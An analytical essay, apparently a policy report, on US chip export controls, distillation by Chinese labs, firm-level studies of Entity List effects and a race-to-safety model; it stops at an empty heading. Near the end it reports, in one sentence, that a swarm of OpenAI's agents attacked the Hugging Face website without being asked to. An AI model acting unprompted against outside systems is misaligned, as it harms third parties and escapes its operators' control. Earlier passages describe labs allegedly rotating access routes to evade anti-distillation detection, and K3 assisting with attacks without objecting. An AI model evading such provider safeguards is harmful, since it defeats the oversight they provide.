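Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer asks the stronger model questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies often distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American AI companies object when a rival distills their models, because their terms of service forbid it.

The method can save a lot of compute in the later stages of training, when a model learns from its own successful attempts at hard problems. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries needs 100 attempts, on average, to produce one correct solution to learn from, while a stronger model that solves it half the time needs two. The stronger model may also solve problems that the weaker one would never solve by itself.

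Distillation is much less useful for the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of words of ordinary text. Buying as much text as DeepSeek used for V3's main training would have cost $370 million at the $25 per million tokens that Anthropic charged in April 2026. A lab that distils therefore still needs many chips of its own.

A Chinese laboratory that relies on distillation also has to wait for an American company to release a model worth copying, so it is easier for the laboratory to follow closely than to overtake. If American companies blocked distillation, a laboratory that seemed a few months behind might turn out to be much further behind.

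### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude?

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. The Next Web notes that he gave no evidence. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, according to China Money Network. This denial is narrower than saying it never trained on Claude's answers.

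Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot must have settled K3's design and done most of its main training before Fable 5's release, so Fable's answers could have helped mainly in the last stages. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer, but Kratsios's claim was about Fable.

More specifically, Anthropic has accused Alibaba's Qwen team of using 25,000 fake accounts for what it called the largest distillation campaign against Claude. Anthropic is well placed to detect such a campaign because it can see who uses its service and what they ask. But it cannot see what a Chinese lab does with the answers or how much they improve the lab's models. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's records, and the company competes with these labs and has argued for tighter chip controls.

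The Decoder sees K3's poor results on hacking tests as further evidence that it was trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of hacking. A model trained on them might be good at programming and general knowledge but bad at hacking, as K3 is.

This argument has several weaknesses. Some American models, including Claude Opus 4.8, did little better than K3 on one of the same tests. K3 also did badly on FrontierMath, even though Claude's safety filters do not block mathematics questions. A simpler explanation is that K3 trails the best American models on the hardest tasks in many fields. The Decoder also reports that K3 helped with attacks without objecting. A model trained on Claude's answers might have learned to refuse, unless Moonshot had removed the refusals before training.

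K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude, but they are only slight evidence for it. Suppose 80 percent of Chinese models trained by distillation would be weak at hacking, and 60 percent of the others would be too. Someone who had put the probability that Moonshot distilled Claude at 50 percent should then raise it only to 57 percent after seeing the results.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened on 21 July to punish distillation, writing that sanctions and blacklisting would be possible. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer of open models for distillation by mid-October. The United States also had a trade truce with China to protect, so the lack of blacklisting doesn't show that the accusations were weak.

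### Both routes narrow in November 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic introduced safeguards that make it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. OpenAI was also trying to stop distillation. The American rule on offshore compute took effect on 19 November. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the efforts against distillation and the offshore compute rule as attacks on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on.

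Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, according to two people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report. One of them said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new limits on compute could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

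The chip rule is unlikely to have caused the first part of this delay, because it took effect more than halfway through the month. If the source is right about the safeguards, the delay is better evidence that a Chinese laboratory depended on distillation than anything published about K3. A laboratory that did not use American models' answers would not be affected when they became harder to get. But the claim comes from one unnamed person, and a model of that size can easily be late for ordinary technical reasons.

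Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expected the gap between releases to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its offshore compute. Cornelißen (2026) calculates in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that Kimi K4 would in that case not arrive until mid-2027. Cornelißen also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3.

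This would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as close to the leading American models as the last. Suppose a laboratory releases a model every T months and is L months behind on each release day. Its lag grows until the next release, so on average it is L + T/2 months behind. Raising T from six to 12 adds three months to that average. The lag for China as a whole would grow less if other Chinese laboratories released good models in between, but the rule restricts them too.

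Moonshot forecast a year between models if it lost all access, which the rule does not impose. But it has already lost some of the compute it wanted. It dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwells in Indonesia within days of the rule's announcement, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

Tencent's warning is better documented because its managers gave it in public. On 18 November its president, Martin Lau, told investors that the next version of its Hunyuan model might take longer because of the rule, but he gave no date. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) lists earlier versions in late April, July, late August and early November, or about one every two months.

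Tencent expected much less trouble running its models. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said it could now run them very efficiently on a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips. Tencent had therefore found a substitute for American chips for running models, but not for training them.

Mitchell also said that Tencent was withdrawing from some compute contracts it had already paid for, and that it might receive refunds in some quarters. Its reported spending could therefore fall even though it still wants the compute. Someone looking only at these figures might wrongly conclude that the chip controls had discouraged it.

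These accounts are hard to verify, because a company that is late with a model has a reason to blame American policy rather than its own engineers, and nobody outside can check how much compute it has lost. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, also blames the chip restrictions for the delays, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), but that judgment relies partly on what Tencent and Alibaba have said. Release dates in 2027 will be better evidence than forecasts made in the week after the rule.

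The market for rented chips offers a little independent evidence, as the Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October, and the price fell 7 percent in the following weeks, though so small a drop could have other causes. If Chinese customers do leave, American developers may get some of the chips their Chinese competitors lose.

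### A smaller model from Z.ai

On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, Z.ai can serve users with far less memory and may be able to keep improving its models while GLM-5.5 is delayed.

GLM-5.4 appears to substitute better design for size. But Z.ai cannot have invented and trained the new design in four days, so the November rule did not prompt it. The longer chip shortage may have, although every developer wants models that are cheaper to run. Z.ai also started from a model it already had, and its own comparison with larger models does not show how GLM-5.4 would perform on unpublished tests.

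Any inventions the rule prompts will take longer to appear. Experts cited in an AFP report, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), expect the rule to reduce access to chips in the short term and give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip development.

### Paying more for the same chips

Getting American chips by other routes takes money and work. If Bloomberg's documents are accurate, Moonshot agreed to pay $64.8 million for its 32 servers, about 4.5 times the roughly $14 million it would have cost to rent them in the United States. The extra $50 million is about nine times the reported cost of V3's final training run.

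Moonshot would not pay so much if it thought it had no chance. It was also looking for Nvidia chips in Europe in early November, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). It wanted them mainly for running models but also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The company was already discussing K4, which would be larger than K3 and need more Blackwells. All this is strong evidence that the controls did not discourage Moonshot, which seems to want more compute than it can easily buy.

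It is much weaker evidence that being denied chips makes a laboratory more inventive. The extra money goes to intermediaries and buys the same chip that an American company gets for less. Moonshot may have had to solve a new problem to link small groups of Blackwells in different data centres, but the solution was useful only because Moonshot had found some Blackwells. Money and engineers' time spent finding chips also can't go to research.

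Access to Nvidia chips may even have delayed the search for alternatives, since a lab that can rent them has less reason to put up with Huawei's software. According to Tom's Hardware, a researcher at a large Chinese technology company told The Information that training a leading model on Chinese chips was difficult or impossible. Few labs had to test this claim while they had other options.

K3 therefore shows what a determined Chinese laboratory can do with expensive and uncertain access to American technology, rather than without it. From February 2027, existing data centres will need licences for larger rentals. Models that Chinese laboratories begin to train after that should be better evidence of what they can do without American technology, especially if the models are trained on Ascend chips. Even then, many Nvidia chips will remain in China, and engineers will still be using what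 they learned from American models.

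## How can one tell what the controls caused?

The controls almost certainly left China with fewer advanced chips than it would otherwise have had. It is much less clear whether they made Chinese companies try harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The evidence that the controls increased effort is fairly good for chipmakers and the state but weak for AI developers, whose spending would probably have risen anyway.

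CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against judging controls by a few striking examples. It discusses solar panels and electric cars, two industries in which China rose without such controls. A Chinese industry that grows under controls might therefore have grown just as fast without them.

### What else changed around the same time

ChatGPT was released less than two months after the first chip rule, and the worldwide AI boom that followed makes the controls appear to have spurred Chinese AI development more than they did. The boom can also completely hide any discouraging effect. Comparing Chinese companies with American ones removes only some of this bias, because the controls may have changed American spending too.

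The Chinese government had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, and in 2014 and 2015 it launched its most ambitious effort to build up the industry, according to CSIS. Because this policy is older than the controls, its effects can be mistaken for theirs, which also biases the answer towards escalation. The national chip funds, for example, came every five years, so a third was likely in 2024 with or without the chip rules. The second fund was 47 percent larger than the first, and the same increase would have made the third about 299 billion yuan. It was actually 344 billion, so by this very rough measure, the chip rules can explain only the last 45 billion. But two earlier funds are too few to establish a trend, and American pressure on Huawei may already have enlarged the second.

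The behaviour of customers is better evidence that the controls had an effect. Domestic suppliers' share of China's chip equipment market rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025, after years of slow progress. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales to China were still growing, but much more slowly than if Chinese factories had not been replacing American equipment. CSIS also links the controls to a 9.8 percent fall in Chinese chip output in 2022, but this is less convincing because the October rule applied for only the last 12 weeks of that year.

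China's move towards self-reliance also extends beyond chips. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links 6.7 million Chinese patents in all fields to the research they probably drew on. Chip controls cannot be the main cause of a change across so many fields.

China's crackdown on its technology companies, which began in late 2020, could bias estimates of the chip controls' effect in either direction. It probably held down investment before the first chip rule, so a later recovery would look as if the controls had spurred it. The crackdown may also have steered companies towards AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang's argument that Beijing used it to push big technology companies into core technologies such as AI and driverless cars. But if the crackdown left founders and investors afraid of the government, their caution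 would look as if the controls had discouraged them.

A shortage of venture capital makes the chip controls seem more discouraging than they were, since a start-up that runs out of money may appear to have given up because of them. However, investors may avoid a start-up partly because it cannot get chips. In that case, treating the whole shortage as a separate cause would understate the controls' effect.

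Stockpiling makes effort seem to collapse when a rule takes effect. Suppose a company that normally buys 100 chips a quarter hears that a rule is coming. It buys 180 chips in the quarter before the rule and 20 in the quarter after. Its purchases fall by 89 percent from one quarter to the next, but its total for the two quarters is the same as usual. Stockpiles also delay the loss of compute, so a study that ends too early will find that the controls did little.

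Leaks cause the same kind of delay. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) studied monthly trade in 32 types of chip-related product from January 2017 to August 2024, comparing products the United States had restricted with products it had not. American exports of restricted chips to China fell 21 percent, but other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment rose 66.2 percent, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase became clear after about eight months. The European Union's equipment exports to China rose 139 percent and Japan's rose 65 percent.

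This makes the controls on tools look weaker than they might be if all the suppliers joined in. It is also some of the best evidence of escalation by Chinese chipmakers. Bonnet and colleagues found no significant fall in American equipment exports, so Chinese factories seem to have bought more equipment in total, not just switched suppliers. Some were probably stocking up before the Netherlands and Japan tightened their own rules, so part of the increase was probably equipment they would otherwise have bought later.

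### China with the best chipmaking machines

In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), chip industry historian Chris Miller describes what might have happened without the controls. In his account, SMIC receives its first EUV machine in 2019 and then buys many more. The Chinese government pays for a rapid expansion. SMIC becomes the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC but ahead of Samsung and Intel, and Western companies invest less because they expect it to push prices down. The memory maker CXMT also gets better tools, which help it make high-bandwidth memory.

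If Miller is right, China could be trying harder than it would have without the controls and still be making far fewer chips. Suppose that without the controls, SMIC would have spent $10 billion on factories with EUV machines and made 10 units of chips per billion, or 100 in all. With older machines, it makes only 3 units per billion. Even if the state responds to the controls by raising spending by half, to $15 billion, SMIC makes 45 units, less than half of what it would have made without them.

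But Miller's account does not show that effort rose. Miller assumes heavy public investment even without the controls, and the state might have spent more on a company that could buy the best machines.

The assumption that SMIC could have afforded many EUV machines is sound. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) puts their price at $150 million to $400 million each, so 20 would have cost $3 billion to $8 billion, and China's second chip fund had about $28 billion. ASML's output was a tighter limit than money, because the company makes only a few dozen a year and TSMC, Samsung and Intel wanted them too. SMIC's loss of its first machine is also unusually clear evidence of a control's effect. SMIC had already ordered the machine and had no chance to stockpile. An analyst quoted in The Wire China's *The Chip Choke Point* (2021) said that the new American approach surprised the Dutch government.

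It is less certain that SMIC would have used the machines well enough to pass Samsung. Samsung and Intel could buy EUV machines and still fell behind TSMC. But SMIC's engineers have done well with worse equipment. SemiAnalysis judged that the Kirin 9000S, a Huawei phone chip that SMIC made without EUV, would have been close to the best in 2021. It also thought that SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, was good while Samsung's was poor. This supports Miller's confidence in SMIC, but it also means that the ban on EUV did not keep SMIC from making chips that good. The ban probably did more to limit how many such chips SMIC could make, and how cheaply.

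Miller's scenario is weakest on who would have bought the chips. If the United States had imposed no controls, Chinese AI companies could have kept buying Nvidia's best chips, and Huawei could have kept using TSMC. Chinese customers had long preferred foreign chips, so SMIC might have used its excellent machines mostly to make phone chips. SMIC would more plausibly have become a large maker of AI chips if the United States had let it buy the machines but still restricted Nvidia and Huawei, or if Beijing had forced companies to buy Chinese chips anyway.

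Miller points to older chips. Chinese factories could buy the tools to make these, and they expanded until Western companies had less reason to invest. CSIS reports that China now has about half of the world's capacity for these chips. But they are much easier to make than advanced chips, and some of the money spent on them might have gone into advanced chips if the controls had not blocked the tools for making those. The comparison is better evidence for a large expansion by SMIC without the controls than for second place in AI chips.

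The ban has also led to an effort in China to copy ASML's EUV machines. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built one with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines, according to CSIS. China would have had much less reason to do this if SMIC could have ordered the machines from ASML. So far there is only a single machine in a laboratory, and it is not yet used to make chips.

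### Studies of restricted companies

Economists have tried to measure the effect of American restrictions by comparing Chinese companies subject to them with similar companies that are not. Most use the Entity List, an American blacklist whose members need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the changes in the two groups. If a listed company's patents fall from 100 to 95 while those of a similar unlisted company rise from 100 to 105, the estimated effect is a loss of 10 patents.

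*Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, matched companies listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted ones in the same industry that had similar patent histories. Listing reduced a company's patent applications by 9.9 percent. The reduction was 14 percent when frequently cited patents were given more weight.

The whole decline in patenting came from companies that had worked with American inventors before. Companies without such partners did not reduce their patenting, and by some measures increased it. Declines were also smaller at companies that already had many patents, as Doraszelski's theory of accumulated knowledge would predict. The controls affected companies that were not on the list as well. Their patenting fell in fields that build on the restricted technologies and rose modestly in fields that supply them, perhaps because restricted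 companies needed new domestic suppliers.

An earlier American rule seems to have had the opposite effect. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses, after dropping 18 of the 77 product types it had proposed to cover. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. The restricted companies raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Their imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so they did not fully replace the American goods with imports from elsewhere.

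The research spending result is less certain than the patent result. When Liu and colleagues compared only companies with very similar histories, the increase in patents was still statistically significant, but the increase in research spending was not. American officials also dropped products from the rule partly because they had less military value, and the Chinese government may have given more help to companies that used the militarily important ones, with or without the rule.

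Domestic suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their related patents. The increase was about 0.07 patents per company a year, which implies a rise from only about 0.02 to 0.09. This is evidence that some suppliers tried to replace the foreign goods, but not that they succeeded.

The two studies may disagree because the restrictions took away different things. The 2007 rule mainly cut off goods, which a company can try to make or do without. Listing also disrupted work with American inventors, who are harder to replace. The October 2022 chip rule did both, restricting chips and tools and stopping American staff from helping advanced Chinese factories.

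Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of research. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American companies' patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in restricted fields. Chinese companies' applications abroad fell too, probably because they had less reason to invent for an American market that was closing to them. A company may also stop patenting in a country where it no longer sells, even if it does as much research as before.

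Other studies measure research spending, which is closer to effort. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that listing raised a company's research spending relative to its size by 16.58 percent in the following year. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* also found increases in research spending and patents between 2017 and 2022.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025) question such results in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*. They studied companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022. Because the American government tends to list productive, heavily subsidised companies, they compared companies on the government's list with similar ones that were not on it. Research spending did not change significantly, but total assets fell by about 6 percent in the first year. If a company with assets of 100 spends 5 on research and its assets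 shrink to 94, its research intensity rises from 5 to 5.3 percent without any extra research spending. That increase of about 6 percent could explain part of the reported 16.58 percent, but probably not all. The fall in assets also disappeared when they used a different statistical method.

Their results suggest why research did not fall either. Government subsidies to listed companies rose by about 23 percent, mostly for those under the strictest rules, and companies under milder rules built up their inventories. The restrictions may have made research less rewarding, and the subsidies may have offset that loss.

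Huawei, which the United States added to the Entity List in 2019, increased its research spending from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022. That was growth of about 12 percent a year, down from about 19 percent a year over the three years before 2018. At the earlier rate, spending would have reached about 206 billion yuan in 2022. No company can grow that fast forever, and Huawei had lost much of its revenue, so keeping research growing at all took determination. Still, its spending alone cannot prove that the listing made it do more research.

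The damage to companies' sales is clearer. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses accounts from 2012 to 2024, including those of private companies. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, averaged over up to five years. It had no significant effect on solvency, the ability to pay debts. Companies therefore had about 60 percent more staff for each yuan of revenue than before, which is more consistent with a constraint on what they could make or sell than with a decision to give up.

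But the study could use only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese companies on the list, and each needed at least three years of accounts after it was added. A company that closed soon after being added would be missing, so Albertson and colleagues cannot tell how many companies the restrictions forced to close, although closure is the most extreme form of discouragement.

Han, Jiang and Mei conclude that the separation of American and Chinese technology has brought more patents but not more profits. According to VoxChina, Chinese companies became less efficient as they reinvented things they could once have bought. This fits the contest model, which predicts that a laggard will put in more effort and get less from it when its costs and its prize both rise.

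None of these studies can measure the response of China as a whole. Suppose the controls lead Beijing to support the entire industry, so that listed companies raise research spending from 100 to 110 and unlisted ones from 100 to 120. The difference-in-differences estimate would be a loss of 10, although both groups are spending more because of the controls. The problem is worse for the October 2022 rule, which applies to the whole country and so leaves no unaffected Chinese companies for comparison. Looking at a few weeks around each announcement, as Jin and colleagues did with copies of code, excludes some slow changes but also misses effects that take years to appear, such as a new factory.

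### The supercomputer that followed a ban

People who think controls spur China on often mention its supercomputers. In 2015 the United States refused to let Intel supply chips for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, because of its possible use in nuclear weapons research. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which ran on Chinese processors and was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard test.

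The refusal cannot have been the reason China began to build TaihuLight. Engineers need several years to design a new processor, and TaihuLight contains 40,960 processors. The same family of processors had already powered another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway BlueLight, in 2011. The refusal may have made officials more eager to finish TaihuLight or to use Chinese processors in later machines, but the project was already well under way.

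The upgrade to Tianhe-2 is a better test. Its engineers replaced the Intel chips with a Chinese accelerator called Matrix-2000, but with a delay of years, and the upgraded machine entered the world rankings in 2018. Even in this case, they had presented the accelerator by July 2015, so they must have started work on it before the refusal became public.

Supercomputers are also easier to protect from a ban than an AI industry. The state needed only one machine and did not have to sell anything at a profit. TaihuLight was slower than Tianhe-2 on a test that depends more on memory, a weakness that would matter a great deal to a company running AI models for customers.

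Later cases are harder to follow. In 2021 the United States blacklisted seven Chinese supercomputing organisations, including the centre in Wuxi that houses TaihuLight, as Cao and colleagues note. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that American restrictions probably led China to publish less about its machines. If so, a healthy Chinese programme could look as if it had been abandoned. The number of Chinese systems added to the study's database fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024, and the study concludes that secrecy has had only a limited effect on its data.

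### The evidence for each group

The ratings below show how strong the evidence is that the controls caused each response, not just that the response occurred. Each cell ends with an observation that would overturn its rating.

| Group | Discouragement | Escalation | Substitution | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big technology firms | Very weak. Their AI spending rose sharply, though the boom could hide a small effect. Overturned if they cut spending while good chips were freely available. | Weak. The AI boom explains most of the rise. Overturned if internal budgets show increases made in response to chip rules. | Strong for running models, weak for training. Beijing's orders are part of the cause. Overturned if firms would have chosen Chinese chips with Nvidia's on open sale. | Strong. They ordered far more Nvidia chips than they could get. Overturned if H200s went unsold at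 normal prices with both governments allowing sales. |
| Start-ups | Weak. 01.AI and Baichuan stopped training large models, but Chinese rivals and scarce capital explain this as well. Overturned if founders turned down affordable chips because the American lead was too large. | Weak. Z.ai and Moonshot raised large sums during a worldwide boom. Overturned if their investors paid more because of the controls. | Moderate. DeepSeek fitted its training to the H800 and plans a large Huawei cluster. Overturned if its records show that it would have made the same choices with H100s. | Strong. Moonshot turned away subscribers and sought Nvidia chips at high prices. Overturned if such companies had suitable chips standing idle. |
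| Chipmakers | Very weak. Huawei and CXMT are expanding. Overturned if they cancelled factories despite having tools and customers. | Moderate. Equipment purchases rose after the rules, but some were stockpiling and the policy is older. Overturned if plans from before the rules show the same expansion. | Strong for equipment that makes older chips, moderate for AI chips. Overturned for AI chips if Huawei's output falls once its foreign memory runs out. | Strong. They lack EUV machines and enough advanced memory. Overturned if SMIC matched TSMC's quality, output and cost without EUV. |
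| The state | Very weak. The third chip fund was larger than the first two combined. Overturned if Beijing cut support for chips and AI much more than for other industries. | Moderate. Funding grew and rules on buying Chinese chips tightened, but both continue an older policy. Overturned if officials had settled these measures before October 2022. | Strong. Beijing barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Overturned if it had planned the same ban before the controls. | Weak for money, strong for tools. Beijing can pay for factories but cannot buy EUV machines. Overturned if Chinese EUV machines entered mass production. |

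## Does the episode support the idea that a large lead makes a race safer?

So far the episode gives the idea little support. The controls probably helped American AI companies stay ahead of Chinese ones, but the American companies sped up anyway. Their nearest rivals are other American companies, and American officials cited China as a reason for speed whether it was close behind or further back. The lead could still be valuable, because it would give American developers some months to spare if they ever agreed to slow down.

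### From a lead to safety in three steps

The argument is that a large lead discourages the laggard, which lets the leader slow down and use the time to make its AI safer. In January 2025 Amodei argued only that chip controls could produce such a lead. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips, and thought that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. If China couldn't get them, the United States and its allies would "at least temporarily" be the only ones with such AI. They might then keep their lead for good, since AI can help build better AI.

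Amodei wanted to stop China from gaining military dominance, and he did not propose that the leader in the race slow down. A year later, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. In September 2026, he called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that developers could use the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He thought a coordinated slowdown could leave the American lead intact.

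### Why a lead leaves room for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

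Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Doing so is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The second team therefore gains by cutting safety only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can choose any safety level up to Δ/e without being overtaken. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. Doubling the lead reduces that chance to 40 percent.

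In this model, a large lead makes a race safer if the laggard is so far behind that cutting corners on safety would not be worth the risk, even if it keeps trying to catch up. The evidence that Chinese companies kept trying therefore doesn't count against this version of the argument, unless their efforts shrink the lead.

However, greater enmity can outweigh a larger lead. If controls increase the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raise enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.44. More competitors usually increase the risk too. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

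### American spending kept rising

American companies have raised their spending, whereas the leader in the all-pay auction described earlier halves its spending when the laggard's costs double. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, they planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion that year. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and all but Microsoft spent more cash than they took in. Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027.

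The four companies might have spent even more if China had been closer, since the AI boom could hide a modest drop in effort. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July 2026, so if a comfortable lead had been holding American spending down, spending plans should have risen afterwards. Instead, the top of the companies' combined spending range fell by $5 billion between July and October. Microsoft had cut its plan because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. This is a weak test, though, because companies plan data centres years ahead, and several expect to spend much more in 2027.

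The companies attribute their spending mainly to demand. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, and called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reported in March that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft still had more demand for AI computing than they could meet. That unmet demand gives them a reason to build whatever happens in China.

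### The nearest rival is American

A model with one American and one Chinese player leaves out most of the competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of American companies racing for market share and investors' money. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

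Suppose a second American company joins the auction, so that two American companies have unit costs of 1, a Chinese company has a unit cost of 2, and the prize is 100. The Chinese company stays out because it could not expect to cover its costs against two stronger rivals. The two American companies still spend 50 each on average, as they would if China did not exist, so the Chinese company's withdrawal does not slow the race between them.

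The safety model gives a similar result, because the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-ranked team. In November 2026 that team was OpenAI, also American, whose best model was only three points behind Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index. Pushing a third-placed Chinese laboratory further behind would not make the leader any safer.

China could still matter if its developers were much more hostile to an American victory than American companies are to each other's. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel equal enmity, but mention that a fuller model could vary it. The leader's safety level would then be limited by the lowest value of Δ/e among its rivals, where Δ is its lead over a rival and e is that rival's enmity.

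| Situation | Limit set by the American rival | Limit set by the Chinese rival | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild American rivalry, no controls | 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 | 0.4/1 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mild American rivalry, controls | 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 | 0.6/1 = 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Fierce American rivalry, no controls | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 | 0.4/1 = 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Fierce American rivalry, controls | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 | 0.6/1 = 0.6 | 0.2 |

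Controls help in this example only when American companies are not competing too fiercely. Amodei's plan also deals with that competition. Its second step is for AI companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. He says this would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, although he does not insist on that order.

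### What Americans said after R1 and K3

After DeepSeek released R1, Amodei wrote that export controls had become even more important. Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, suggested strengthening both the controls and tariffs on Chinese goods, according to Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”*. Neither man argued against safety work in these responses.

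Others did use China to argue against regulation. Abiri quotes Vice President JD Vance, who warned in a Paris speech three weeks after R1's release that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. In March 2025 OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. R1 cannot have started this trend, because President Trump issued his order against AI rules that might threaten American leadership only three days after the model's release, before most people had heard of R1.

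K3 drew similar reactions in July 2026. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called it "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation, according to *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026). DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Trump threatened to block access to Chinese models and that Beijing called such threats "technological bullying". Axios wrote that the administration faced a dilemma, because tougher safety rules could slow American laboratories just as China sped up, but looser rules could let dangerous capabilities out.

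By September, American companies had pulled ahead again, and some of their leaders asked for a slowdown. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Amodei was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face without being asked to. But these reasons had little to do with having a comfortable lead.

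Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026) reports that Trump rejected the idea within two days and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. He also said that the United States had to keep its lead over China (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026). Reuters reported in November that he no longer minded guardrails, as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. American officials therefore treated a narrow lead as a reason to hurry and a wider one as something to protect, which is poor evidence that an even larger lead would persuade them to slow down.

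### How much time a lead can buy

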